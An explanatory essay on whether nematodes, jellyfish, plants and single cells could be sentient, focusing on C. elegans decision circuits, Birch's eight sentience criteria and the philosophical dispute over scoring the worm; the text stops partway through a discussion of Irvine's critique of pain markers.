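# Sentience in nematodes, jellyfish, plants and single cells

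## What is being asked, and what counts as evidence

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Almost all scientists agree that mammals are sentient, most agree that birds are, and many now take the possibility seriously for octopuses, crabs and insects. A smaller number of biologists and philosophers have proposed some kind of experience in nematode worms with about three hundred neurons, in jellyfish, in plants, and in single cells, including bacteria. The behaviour behind these proposals is often real and sometimes surprising, but it is harder to establish what behaviour can reveal about inner life in creatures so unlike people.

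### Experience, feeling, damage and intelligence

The broadest term in this debate is phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A creature has it if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be that creature. A child chasing a ball across a field feels the grass and the effort of running, but the ball feels nothing as it flies.

Sentience is narrower than consciousness because it requires valence, the good or bad quality of a feeling. Staring at a blank grey wall is an experience, but for most people it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A creature whose experiences were all like that would be conscious but not sentient. This possibility is worth considering for simple animals, since the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nervous systems produced a contentless feeling, something like static on a television. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the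 philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) prefers the narrower term because valence is most of what matters ethically. For example, a painkiller would be useful if it removed the unpleasantness of a pain but left the patient aware of the injury, but not if it hid the injury's location and left the unpleasantness.

Nociception is detecting and reacting to harmful stimuli, with or without feeling pain. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand back by reflex before it hurts. Pain can also occur without nociception, as when people who have lost a leg feel pain in the missing foot, where no receptors remain. So a worm that recoils from acid has shown nociception, but whether the acid hurts it is still an open question.

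Intelligence is also distinct from sentience. An infant feels hunger before it can add, while a pocket calculator can do long division and presumably feels nothing.

Some researchers use "sentience" in a much weaker sense. In 2022 a team that had taught cultured brain cells to play the video game *Pong* defined it as "responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes". Birch objects that almost any living cell would meet this definition, including the cells of a brain-dead person. Cells and plants may well be sentient in this sense, but that doesn't imply that they feel anything.

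### Nerves, brains and the tree of life

A neuron is a cell specialised for passing signals to other cells. Like other living cells, it keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow through and the voltage shifts. An action potential is a large shift that typically lasts a few thousandths of a second. It renews itself as it travels, so it reaches the far end of the cell undiminished. At that end is a synapse, the junction with the next cell. At most synapses, the first neuron releases a chemical that makes the second more or less likely to fire; at others, current passes directly between the cells.

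In a nerve net, neurons spread through the body without a single centre. A brain is a concentration of neurons, usually in the head, that combines signals from several senses and steers the body as a whole. The line between brains and other clusters of neurons is not sharp. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a ring of about 185 neurons in its head, and researchers increasingly call it a brain. Action potentials do not require neurons. Many plants and the single-celled *Paramecium* produce them, so electrical signalling alone does not show that an organism has a nervous system.

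Bacteria, single-celled swimmers, plants, jellyfish and worms are on separate branches of the tree of life, rather than in a sequence leading up to people. Bacteria belong to one of the oldest branches. Ciliates (single cells such as *Paramecium* and *Stentor* that swim with rows of tiny hairs), plants and animals are all eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus. Their lineages separated well over a billion years ago, and on most current reconstructions a *Paramecium* is no more closely related to animals than an oak is. Among animals, the cnidarians (jellyfish, sea anemones, corals and the small freshwater polyp *Hydra*) split off before the common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates lived. Among that ancestor's descendants, nematodes are on the same side as insects and are more closely related to crabs than to earthworms.

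All of these organisms have equally long evolutionary histories, so jellyfish are not an early stage in the evolution of worms. The nematode's tiny nervous system may be a reduced version of its ancestors'. A finding in one branch applies to another only if there is reason to think that both inherited the trait or evolved it separately. Good evidence of pain in crabs would therefore be only weak evidence of pain in *Hydra*.

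### Kinds of learning, and which ones involve awareness

Learning comes up in nearly every case, and the word covers abilities of very different complexity. In habituation, an organism responds less and less to a repeated harmless stimulus, for reasons other than fatigue or sensory adaptation, as when a person stops noticing a ticking clock. Sensitisation is roughly the reverse. After an injury or a shock, an organism reacts more strongly to later stimuli, even mild ones. Neither requires the organism to connect one thing with another.

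Classical conditioning is a form of associative learning in which an organism learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. The sound is the conditioned stimulus, and the food, which already mattered to the dog, is the unconditioned stimulus. In delay conditioning the two overlap in time. In trace conditioning the conditioned stimulus ends before the unconditioned stimulus begins, so the organism has to connect them across a gap. Operant (or instrumental) conditioning, another form of associative learning, links an action to its outcome, as when a rat presses a lever more often because food follows. In reversal learning the experimenter swaps the rule, and the animal must unlearn the old one.

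Researchers have asked which of these kinds of learning people can manage without awareness. In a 1998 experiment, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone and then blew a puff of air at the eye. When there was a gap between tone and puff, a procedure called trace conditioning, only those who could report the connection learned to blink at the tone. Amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory depends on, learned at a normal rate when the tone and puff overlapped but failed when there was a gap. According to *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*, Clark and Squire took this to mean that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge. One possible reason, according to *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, is that a brain cannot keep a ready-made circuit for every possible pair of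 events at every possible interval, so it has to pick out the first event and hold on to it.

Learning to associate stimuli that overlap in time requires far less. Birch cites studies in which people learned such associations from images shown too briefly to see, and in which rats' spinal cords learned them after being disconnected from the brain. In one of the more careful human studies, learning from an unseen image failed once the gap between the stimuli exceeded about 17 milliseconds. There is also tentative evidence that awareness helps with reversal learning and with operant tasks in which different cues call for different responses.

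None of this is secure, and critics dispute both parts of the contrast between trace and delay conditioning. *Fishnition* cites successful trace conditioning with a hidden tone or image, and in patients in a vegetative state, which suggests that bridging a gap between stimuli may not need awareness. *In the Blink of an Eye* summarises the argument of Peter Lovibond and David Shanks, who doubt that anyone has shown even delay conditioning to be unconscious, because the experiments measured awareness poorly. The name of a procedure can also mislead. Single neurons taken from a sea slug will fire more often after a reward signal, which technically counts as operant conditioning, but few people would take this as evidence of experience. The human results give some reason to rank trace conditioning and reversal learning above simple classical conditioning as evidence, but they do not establish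 that a worm bridges the gap in the same way a person does.

### Markers and how to count them

Animals cannot report what they feel, so researchers look for markers, which are observable traits that make sentience more likely but don't prove it. Markers are like the symptoms a doctor uses to diagnose an illness. No single marker is conclusive, and an animal can lack one and still be sentient, but the case gets stronger as more are found.

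The list in widest use comes from a practical problem. The British government was drafting a law on animal sentience and needed to know whether to include octopuses, crabs and their relatives. It commissioned a review, and Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria. They adapted these from seven that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991, mainly with vertebrates in mind. In paraphrase, the animal:

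1. has nociceptors, nerve receptors that respond to harmful stimuli;
2. has brain regions that integrate information from different senses;
3. has nerve pathways connecting the nociceptors to those regions;
4. responds differently to harm under painkillers, anaesthetics or its own neurotransmitters, in a way that fits a change in felt pain or distress;
5. makes motivational trade-offs, weighing a harm against a possible reward and deciding flexibly;
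6. protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending or guarding the injured spot;
7. learns associations involving harmful stimuli, beyond classical conditioning with a single overlapping signal;
8. values painkillers when injured, for instance by learning to take them or by putting them ahead of food.

The original seventh criterion accepted any associative learning. The team tightened it the following year, after thirty published commentaries on their work.

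Reviewers assign each criterion a confidence level, from "very high" to "none", based on the amount and quality of the research. They then count the criteria rated "high" or "very high".

| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence of sentience |
| 5–6 | Strong evidence |
| 3–4 | Substantial evidence |
| 2 | Some evidence |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely |

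Octopuses reached seven and true crabs five. Penaeid shrimps, which include many farmed prawns, reached one, mostly because hardly anyone had studied them. The bottom grade therefore covers organisms whose sentience is unknown because nobody has looked for the traits, as well as organisms whose sentience is unlikely because good studies have looked and found the traits missing.

A marker can raise someone's estimate that an animal is sentient even if they doubt the theory behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives a 20% chance to a theory on which finding wound-guarding would raise an animal's probability of sentience from 10% to 60%, and thinks that on every other theory it makes no difference. If their confidence in the theories stays fixed, the discovery raises the overall probability from 10% to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, which is 20%. Birch hopes this reasoning will allow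 people with quite different theories of consciousness to agree on a list of markers.

The grades are less firm than they sound. The review recommends treating animals as sentient in welfare law if they meet five of the eight criteria. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework for animal sentience*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) stress that meeting five doesn't necessarily make sentience more likely than not. They note that an unconscious human meets the first four. They still defend the threshold because it is more demanding than past practice. When the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds in 1970, the published evidence would have satisfied about three criteria. Researchers still disagree about whether markers of this kind track sentience at all.

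Birch and colleagues excluded habituation and sensitisation partly because animals without a central nervous system, such as sea anemones, show sensitisation, and they wanted criteria that such animals would not meet. They thought, on the evidence available in 2021, that jellyfish and anemones would not convincingly meet any of the eight criteria. The first four explicitly refer to nerves or brain regions, so a plant or a bacterium could meet at most four, however it behaved. That may be the right way to build the list, since the best-supported theories tie sentience to brains. But a plant's low score partly reflects that assumed link, and a biologist who rejects the link has no reason to be persuaded by the score.

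### Candidates, investigation priorities and neither

Because we can't be certain whether an organism is sentient, Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes asking instead whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither. Current evidence can answer that question.

A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that "it would be irresponsible to ignore" in policy decisions affecting the system. It must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions against them. It is not enough that sentience can't be ruled out, because nobody can currently rule it out for anything.

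An investigation priority does not qualify as a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly lead to it being recognized as one, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one. Birch counts adult insects as candidates and nematodes as investigation priorities. He does not count single-celled organisms as candidates, since they have nothing like the brain structures that the better-supported theories require.

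These categories do not measure how likely an organism is to feel anything. A worm unaffected by human activity could not be an investigation priority, even if it were biologically identical to one in a farmer's field. An organism can fail to qualify as a candidate either because there is clear evidence that it lacks the relevant structures or because there is hardly any evidence at all.

When people talk about sentience, they often confuse the question of whether anyone knows if an organism is sentient with the question of whether there is a definite fact to know. The number of hairs on Napoleon's head at Waterloo was either odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which. But there may be no definite answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even after someone has counted every hair.

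Sentience may have no sharp boundary, just as baldness has none, though much of the writing on animal minds assumes that a real boundary exists, whether or not researchers can find it. Birch describes a view on which "phenomenal consciousness" refers loosely to several brain processes that can occur separately. On this view, theorists are describing different processes, each convinced that the others have missed the essence of consciousness. A nematode might have some of these processes and lack others. More experiments could show which ones it has, but even a complete account of its nervous system would not settle whether it is sentient if the word has no definite application to it.

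## The nematode C. elegans: 302 neurons and a choice between food and harm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in rotting plant matter, eats bacteria and usually dies within about three weeks. Most are hermaphrodites, which have 302 neurons each. It was the first animal whose nervous system biologists mapped completely, which makes it a useful test case. Researchers have traced, from cell to cell, much of how the worm decides to put up with harm to get a reward, which nobody can yet do for a crab or a bee.

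### The wiring map and its gaps

The hermaphrodite's neurons form about 8,000 chemical synapses, according to *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023). They also form 890 electrical synapses, called gap junctions. Most neurons come in left-right pairs that share a three-letter name, so "ASH" refers to two cells.

Of the 302 neurons, 85 are sensory and respond to chemicals, touch, temperature, light or sound. Another 81 are interneurons, which carry signals between other neurons, and roughly a third of all 302 drive the muscles. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, describe three layers of interneurons between the senses and the muscles, most of them in the ring of neurons in the head. The last layer consists of command interneurons, including the pair AVB, which drives the worm forwards, and the pair AVA, which drives it backwards. Signals also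 travel within a layer and back towards the senses. Among the connections that all adult worms share, about 45% run towards the muscles, 35% link neurons of the same class and 20% run back towards the senses.

The map includes every neuron but still has gaps. About 800 connections appear in every adult, but about as many differ from worm to worm, and most of those are weak. The map also doesn't show how active each neuron is or whether the worm is hungry. Most importantly, it omits chemical signals that drift between neurons without a synapse, including the one that hunger acts on when the worm chooses between food and harm.

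### Crossing the ring

In the best-studied version of this choice, a worm must cross a barrier that could dry it out to reach the source of a food smell. Earlier experiments used copper, which is toxic to worms, as the barrier. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, used fructose because a strong sugar solution draws water out of a worm's body and can kill it. They drew a fructose ring one centimetre across on a plate of agar jelly without food. Outside the ring they put two small drops of diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. They waited five minutes for the sugar to soak in, placed ten worms in the middle, and counted how many had left the ring after fifteen minutes. They ran each condition at least five times.

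About 30% of the worms left a ring of 2 M fructose (two moles per litre) when there was no smell outside it, since worms tend to wander anyway. When there was a smell of diacetyl outside, 80% left. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor showed no such increase. A 3 M ring kept almost all the worms inside despite the smell. Fifteen minutes without food did not change this, but about half the worms crossed the 3 M ring after an hour without food, and more did after five hours. This behaviour meets the usual definition of a motivational trade-off.

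The worm's choice depends mainly on three pairs of neurons. AWA responds to diacetyl, and ASH responds to fructose. Both send signals through other neurons to RIM, which diacetyl inhibits and fructose excites. When RIM is active, the worm is more likely to back up and turn.

Ghosh and colleagues found that RIM affects this choice by making ASH more sensitive to fructose, although its connections to the movement neurons suggest that it compares the two signals and steers the worm accordingly. When RIM is active, it releases tyramine, a chemical related to adrenaline, which drifts to ASH and binds to a receptor there called TYRA-2. ASH then responds more to fructose and excites RIM more strongly, and RIM releases more tyramine. In a well-fed worm this loop amplifies the threat signal. Hunger inhibits RIM, which weakens the loop, so ASH responds less to the same ring.

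Several experiments support this account. Mutants that could not make tyramine, or that lacked the receptor, readily crossed the 3 M ring towards the smell, although they avoided the ring normally when there was no smell. Restoring the receptor in ASH alone made the receptor mutants cautious again. In fed worms engineered so that histamine shut down their RIM neurons, histamine raised crossing to about 50%, and an hour without food did not raise it further. Adding tyramine to the plate made hungry worms behave like fed ones.

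After five hours without food, even mutants lacking the receptor became bolder, so longer hunger must also act through something other than the receptor. One candidate is an insulin-like signal from the intestine. *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity* describes this signal as helping hungry worms cross a repellent barrier.

A weighted sum gives a rough picture of the choice. Suppose, using invented weights, that the smell adds 5 points in favour of crossing. Each unit of fructose concentration subtracts 2 points in a fed worm but only 1.5 in a hungry one, because the hungry worm's tyramine loop is weaker. A positive total favours crossing.

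| Worm | Smell outside? | Ring | Total | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Yes | 2 M | 5 − (2 × 2) = +1 | Crossing |
| Fed | Yes | 3 M | 5 − (2 × 3) = −1 | Turning back |
| Hungry | Yes | 3 M | 5 − (1.5 × 3) = +0.5 | Crossing |
| Hungry | No | 3 M | 0 − (1.5 × 3) = −4.5 | Turning back |

RIM's activity fluctuates at random in real worms, so the total is better understood as changing the odds of a switch than as causing a sharp one at zero. The sum also leaves out time. Ghosh and colleagues built a computer model in which tyramine had to accumulate and fade over several minutes to reproduce the worms' behavior. They suggest that tyramine acts as a form of memory, keeping the worm alert to a danger that its senses would otherwise get used to.

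Other conflicts involve different chemistry. Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans*, gave worms a patch of food next to a repellent odour. Silencing RIM and a neighbouring pair of neurons did not change whether the worms left the food. With fructose, tyramine makes ASH more sensitive, but with the repellent octanol it dampens one of the signals that sensitise ASH. A more recent study, *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, reports that gut infections can override hunger's influence on such choices through the immune system's effect on serotonin. RIM takes part in many of the worm's trade-offs, but these results make it harder to argue that all of them pass through a single centre that compares good with bad.

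### Electric shock and a possible state of fear

The evidence for something like an emotion comes mostly from one set of experiments. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) put worms on a small patch of bacteria and applied alternating current across the plate. At 30 volts the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimetres per second to between 0.2 and 0.3. A five-second shock kept them moving fast for about a minute and a half. At 75 volts most worms slowed during the shock and sped up when it ended. After 45 seconds at that voltage, they stayed fast for more than two minutes. Most conditions included 30 to 46 worms.

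Tee and colleagues suggest that the response may reflect a form of emotion "akin to fear". They rely on a list of features by the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs, in which an emotional state outlasts its trigger, grows with the trigger's strength, has a positive or negative valence, and affects responses to unrelated things.

The evidence is strongest for persistence. The worms kept running long after the current had stopped, so the shock was not just driving their muscles directly. Mutants that could not process certain neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) stayed fast for much longer, which suggests that these chemicals normally end the state.

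The case for valence depends on how the worms treated food. *C. elegans* normally slows down on bacteria. Shocked worms ran as fast when bacteria covered the whole area as they did without food, and their speed did not change as they crossed strips of food. Tee and colleagues infer that the shock is bad enough to outweigh the attraction of food. But the shock might just turn off the slowing reflex, in which case the result would not be evidence either way about whether the worm feels bad. The evidence that the response grows with the shock is also weak, because it comes mainly from comparing two voltages that produce different patterns of movement, and a minute at 75 volts produced no increase in speed. A more informative test would be whether worms learn to avoid a smell that accompanied the shock, or give up food to escape it.

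### Learning, brain states, sleep and opioids

*C. elegans* can learn. It stops reacting to repeated gentle touches, and it learns to associate cues with food and harm. Untrained worms prefer the smell of one disease-causing bacterium to that of their usual laboratory food, but avoid it after exposure to the bacterium. Salt normally attracts worms, but it repels them after they have spent fifteen minutes or more in it without food. This effect fades within five minutes. Pribadi and Chalasani (2022), in *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, conclude that aversive learning follows the same basic principles in the worm as in sea slugs and fruit flies.

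The kinds of learning not yet shown in C. elegans are the ones with some link to awareness in people. Becerra and colleagues report that worms have failed at trace conditioning and that nobody has demonstrated strict, long-term reversal learning in them. They recommend trying again with signals that matter more in a worm's life, such as dangerous bacteria. That seems sensible, since an animal can fail a test because it barely notices the cue.

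Spatial learning is less settled. In a 2021 study by Eleni Gourgou and colleagues, worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze using touch and their sense of body position. According to Zalucki and colleagues, the worms kept doing this after the experimenters removed the food cues. This is the best evidence so far that a worm can act on something it isn't currently sensing. Still, a worm might succeed by learning to bend one way at a junction, without storing anything about where the food was.

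Recordings from many neurons at once show that the worm's brain moves through coordinated patterns of activity. One pattern matches a common sequence in which the worm goes forward, reverses, turns and sets off again. When researchers silenced a neuron important for movement, the pattern continued without the matching motion. Becerra and colleagues conclude that the worm represents its movement commands separately from the movements. This is an internal representation, but of an action rather than of food or danger.

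Worms also sleep, for about two hours at the end of each larval stage. About 75% of the neurons active in a waking worm then become inactive, and sleeping worms react more slowly to harmful stimuli. Isoflurane and ketamine, two anaesthetics that work on people, also affect worms, although propofol does not. These findings only show that the worm has different global states, which would occur whether or not its waking state involved experience. They don't show that experience fades in a sleeping or anaesthetised worm, as it does in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

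The opioid evidence has the same weakness. The worm has an opioid system with components closely related to those in mammals, and its known roles include regulating feeding. An opioid that made a worm less responsive to heat or acid might be relieving pain, or it might only be making the sensory neurons less active. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether only injured worms seek out the drug.

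### Whether the trade-off is evidence of feeling

Becerra and colleagues are the most sympathetic to the idea that the worm is conscious, though they don't claim to have shown it. They assess *C. elegans* against six criteria from several theories of consciousness. They answer "yes" to two, because the worm has distinct global brain states and combines information from different senses. They answer "perhaps" on whether it can flexibly change what it treats as good or bad and whether it has some sense of its own body. They consider it unknown whether its brain states represent things in the world and whether it has selective attention.

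Their main argument is that critics' criteria for sentience are too strict. Maps, memories and attention help an animal use its experiences, but a simpler animal might have a raw feeling such as hunger without any of them. This is possible, but accepting it rules out most of the behavioural tests that could disprove the idea.

One test that Becerra and colleagues still favour uses integrated information, a measure of how much information a system generates beyond what its parts generate separately. One theory of consciousness treats any system with enough of the right kind of integration as conscious. Calculating the measure exactly for a worm is impractical, because 302 neurons would have 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible states even if each neuron could only be on or off. One team got a positive value for an approximate version after reducing the worm's nervous system to six nodes, but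 six simulated nodes are weak evidence about a living worm. Becerra and colleagues propose measuring an approximation in real worms during waking, sleep and anaesthesia. Their case would weaken somewhat if the value stayed equally high throughout. It would strengthen if the value fell sharply during sleep and anaesthesia, as similar measures do in people, though mostly for readers who already take the theory seriously.

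In 2016, the neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have experience but nematodes don't. They think experience depends on a unified model of the body moving through space, which insects use to organise their goal-directed behaviour. They argue that nematodes lack such a model, since a hungry worm just moves around more, at random, and can't head straight for a place where it once found food.

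Zalucki and colleagues reply that the maze experiment shows worms using "sensory maps", and that worms should therefore count as conscious by Barron and Klein's own standard. This goes too far if the worms only learned which way to bend. A worm that took a new route to a remembered source of food, with no scent to follow, would be a much more serious problem for Barron and Klein's contrast between worms and insects. Becerra and colleagues point out that fruit-fly larvae search for food in much the same random way as worms. If random searching rules out consciousness, a fly might only become conscious as it grows up. That would be surprising but not absurd, since the relevant part of a fly's brain develops greatly during metamorphosis.

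Zalucki and colleagues doubt that the worm's trade-offs are evidence of experience. They assume for the sake of argument that the worm is sentient and that its feelings drive its trade-offs. They then look for the neurons responsible, using the example of a hungry worm that delays its retreat from octanol. They combine experiments that silenced neurons with experiments that activated them, and identify five types: the sensory neurons ASH and AWC, and the interneurons AIB, RIM and AVA.

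Zalucki and colleagues then compare this circuit with parts of the human nervous system. In the spinal cord, signals from stretched muscles pass through layers of interneurons to motor neurons, with some shortcuts, much as in the worm. The retina and the primary visual cortex are also layered. But none of these is enough by itself for experience, and people can see flashes of light when a surgeon stimulates the visual system beyond the retina. They conclude that a similar circuit in a worm is unlikely to produce experience, and that trade-offs are therefore poor evidence for it.

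The comparison is less close than it seems, because feedback connections outnumber forward ones in the human visual pathway, while forward connections dominate in the worm. More importantly, it covers only one part of a worm and one part of a person. Even if the trade-off circuit feels nothing, the rest of the worm's nervous system might feel something, just as a person sees even though their retina alone does not.

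Zalucki and colleagues also suggest that once a circuit fully explains a behaviour, there may be nothing left for feeling to explain. They apply this to mammals, citing a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that is necessary and sufficient to make a hungry mouse look for food. But people also have hunger circuits, and they feel hungry. Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour doesn't rule out feeling, though it can make the behaviour weaker evidence of feeling than it first seemed. They would change their view if researchers identified a computation that any animal needs in order to have experiences and then found it in the worm.

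A more precise objection to the worm's trade-off comes from Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*. They accept that trade-offs can be evidence of sentience, but argue that it depends on how the animal makes them. They list seven possible mechanisms, here in paraphrase:

| Mechanism | How the animal settles the conflict | Involves sentience? |
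|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers its feelings along with other information and decides | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels, imagines or remembers several good or bad experiences at once, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
| Attention capture | Motives compete before they reach consciousness, and the animal feels only the winner | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Past feelings shaped a habit that no longer needs them | Yes |
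| Unconscious capture | Unfelt drives suppress one another | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal shaped the habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution built in a rule that roughly balances costs and benefits | No |

Brown and Birch use the worm to illustrate unconscious capture, because hunger suppresses its sensitivity to harm. In their account, attractive and aversive chemicals have opposing effects on the worm's movement, and its nervous system adds these effects together. They find no sign that the worm represents the food itself rather than just responding to the attractant diacetyl, or that hunger contributes to a representation of the worm's overall condition.

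Brown and Birch think the trade-offs that bees and hermit crabs make have some of the features that would make sentience more likely, while those in worms have none. In one experiment, bumblebees chose between a feeder on an uncomfortably hot surface and a cooler one with weaker sugar water. They chose before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned about each feeder. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the pattern of choices was the same even when the feeders were empty. Hermit crabs need a stronger electric shock to make them leave a good shell than a poor one, and they judge a shell by a combination of its size, weight, fit and colour. Brown and Birch still consider this evidence far from conclusive.

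This contrast may be partly because researchers know much more about worms. Almost any decision looks mechanical once its circuit has been mapped, and nobody has mapped the full circuit a crab uses to choose a shell. If the crab's brain also turned out to compute a weighted sum, it would be unfair to dismiss only the worm for doing so. But part of the contrast doesn't depend on knowing the circuits. The bees acted on the remembered value of something they weren't touching or tasting, and no worm in the fructose experiments had to do that.

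Experimenters should be able to give worms a comparable test. They could train worms in a maze where one arm had plenty of food behind a fructose barrier and the other had a little food and no barrier, then remove both the food and the fructose. If the worms' choices still depended on the amounts of food and fructose they had met in training, and if hunger shifted those choices, Brown and Birch would have reason to take the worm's trade-offs more seriously. A fixed preference for turning left or right would not be enough.

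Birch reaches a similar verdict on nematodes in his book, though he describes the mechanism as simpler than it is. He writes that a worm won't cross the barrier unless it is hungry enough, but 80% of the fed worms crossed the 2 M ring when there was food to smell. He also writes that hunger probably inhibits threat detection through a single synapse, but Ghosh and colleagues found that RIM has no synapse onto ASH, and that hunger works by weakening a slow chemical loop. This makes the worm's choice somewhat less like a reflex, since it depends on the past few minutes as well as the present. Birch says the worm lacks an internal representation of a possible reward or threat that it can weigh in advance, and these findings don't show that it has one.

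The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has argued that *C. elegans* satisfies many of the standard markers of pain. Birch thinks it clearly meets only the marker for nociception, which is partly why he treats nematodes as an investigation priority and not as sentience candidates. He doesn't rule them out for having so few neurons, because nobody knows how small a nervous system can be and still support sentience. If worms turned out to meet many of the markers, he would reclassify them as candidates rather than conclude that the markers were wrong.

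## When a worm passes tests for pain

The choice between food and harm is only one of the traits researchers look for as evidence of pain. *C. elegans* also has nociceptors, reacts to morphine and learns to avoid danger, so it could score fairly well on the list of eight criteria. Yet many researchers presume the worm feels nothing. If they are right, the tests may be flawed, and British law now recognises crabs as sentient partly because of the same tests.

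### Two scores for one worm

In a 2024 article, which she summarises in *New paper in Mind & Language*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews finds ample evidence that the worm meets four of the criteria. Worms have nociceptors, and morphine changes their reaction to heat by an amount that depends on the dose. A 2021 map of the neurons in the worm's head shows circuits that carry different kinds of sensory information to a place where they combine. Worms also learn associations involving taste, smell, temperature and oxygen. Birch, by contrast, doubts that the worm meets any criterion beyond the first.

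| Criterion | Generous score | Strict score | What the difference turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Met | Met | No difference |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate the senses | Met | Doubtful | Whether the worm's ring of neurons is enough |
| 3. Pathways from nociceptors to those regions | Not scored | Doubtful | The answer to criterion 2 |
| 4. Painkillers or the animal's own chemicals change its responses | Met | Doubtful | Whether a weaker response means less pain |
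| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Low confidence | Doubtful | Little, since both have doubts |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Not scored | Doubtful | Hardly any evidence |
| 7. Learning beyond simple conditioning | Met | Doubtful | How demanding the learning must be |
| 8. Values painkillers when injured | Not scored | Doubtful | Hardly any evidence |
| **Criteria met** | **4** | **1** | |
| **Grade** | **Substantial evidence** | **Unknown or unlikely** | |

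The generous score could rise to five, the same as true crabs. Anyone who accepts that the worm's head contains an integrating region should probably also accept criterion 3, because the nociceptor ASH sends signals to that region.

Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, gives a third score, crediting the worm with criteria 1, 4 and 7 but thinks it fails criterion 2. The biologist Meghan Barrett adds that a lack of research is unlikely to explain this failure, because the worm's wiring map is complete. But Andrews also relies on a map of the worm's neurons, and Birch himself writes that the worm's brain combines information from several senses. They agree on most of the anatomy but disagree about how much integration the criterion requires, and a better map would not settle that disagreement.

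### Three beliefs that fit together badly

The worm causes trouble for anyone who holds three beliefs:

1. Meeting several of the criteria is substantial evidence of sentience.
2. The worm meets several of the criteria.
3. The worm is not sentient.

All three can be true, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives the worm a 2% chance of being sentient and thinks a score like the worm's is four times as likely in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one. The score should raise their estimate to about 7.5%. They can take the evidence seriously and still think the worm probably isn't sentient. But someone who is nearly certain that the worm feels nothing has to treat its score as a false positive, and then explain why a crab's score isn't one too.

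There are also reasons to doubt the first belief. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, defend the criteria partly by saying they have found no evidence that people unconsciously make trade-offs between injury and reward. Brown and Birch later acknowledged that it is unclear whether anyone has looked for such evidence. Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines*, argues that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria, though a machine could meet the first four only if electronic parts counted as nerves and brain regions.

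Andrews sees three possible responses: accept that the worm is conscious, reject the particular markers it has, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the third. Birch instead denies that the worm meets several of the criteria.

### Accepting the worm

Hardly anyone concludes from the score alone that the worm is conscious. Becerra and colleagues come closest, but they rely mainly on other criteria. Brown and Birch nonetheless think it would be wrong to abandon a test solely because the worm passes it, since nobody can rule out sentience in the worm with enough confidence. Birch goes further and says there is no animal that it would be absurd to regard as sentient.

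A better reason to hesitate is that an animal's score partly depends on how much scientists have studied it. Even Irvine's count of three puts the worm above the little-studied penaeid shrimps, but that doesn't show that a worm is more likely than these shrimps to feel pain. Crump and colleagues call their grades a rule of thumb and allow reviewers to depart from them if the reviewers give a reason. They accept that the worm's failure on other criteria could be such a reason.

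### Irvine's case against the markers

Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, uses the worm as a control. She assumes it has no experiences and asks which supposed signs of pain it shows anyway. She works through fourteen signs that the biologist Lynne Sneddon and colleagues listed in 2014, many of which reappear among the eight criteria.

On her account, an experiment is a valid test of pain only if it changes the animal's pain and that change produces the behaviour the experimenter records. Acid in a trout's lip certainly triggers nociception. If the trout then does something that nociception alone could produce, the experiment hasn't shown that the acid hurt.

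Irvine uses rats to illustrate the problem. Laboratories estimate how much pain a rat is in from the shape of its eyes, nose, cheeks and whiskers. This is reasonable if rats feel pain and their faces change with it. But a rat's grimace is close to a reflex, so it would be very poor evidence that rats can feel pain at all. Researchers who apply signs of pain from mammals to fish or crabs risk overlooking this difference between estimating how much pain an animal is in and showing that it can feel pain.

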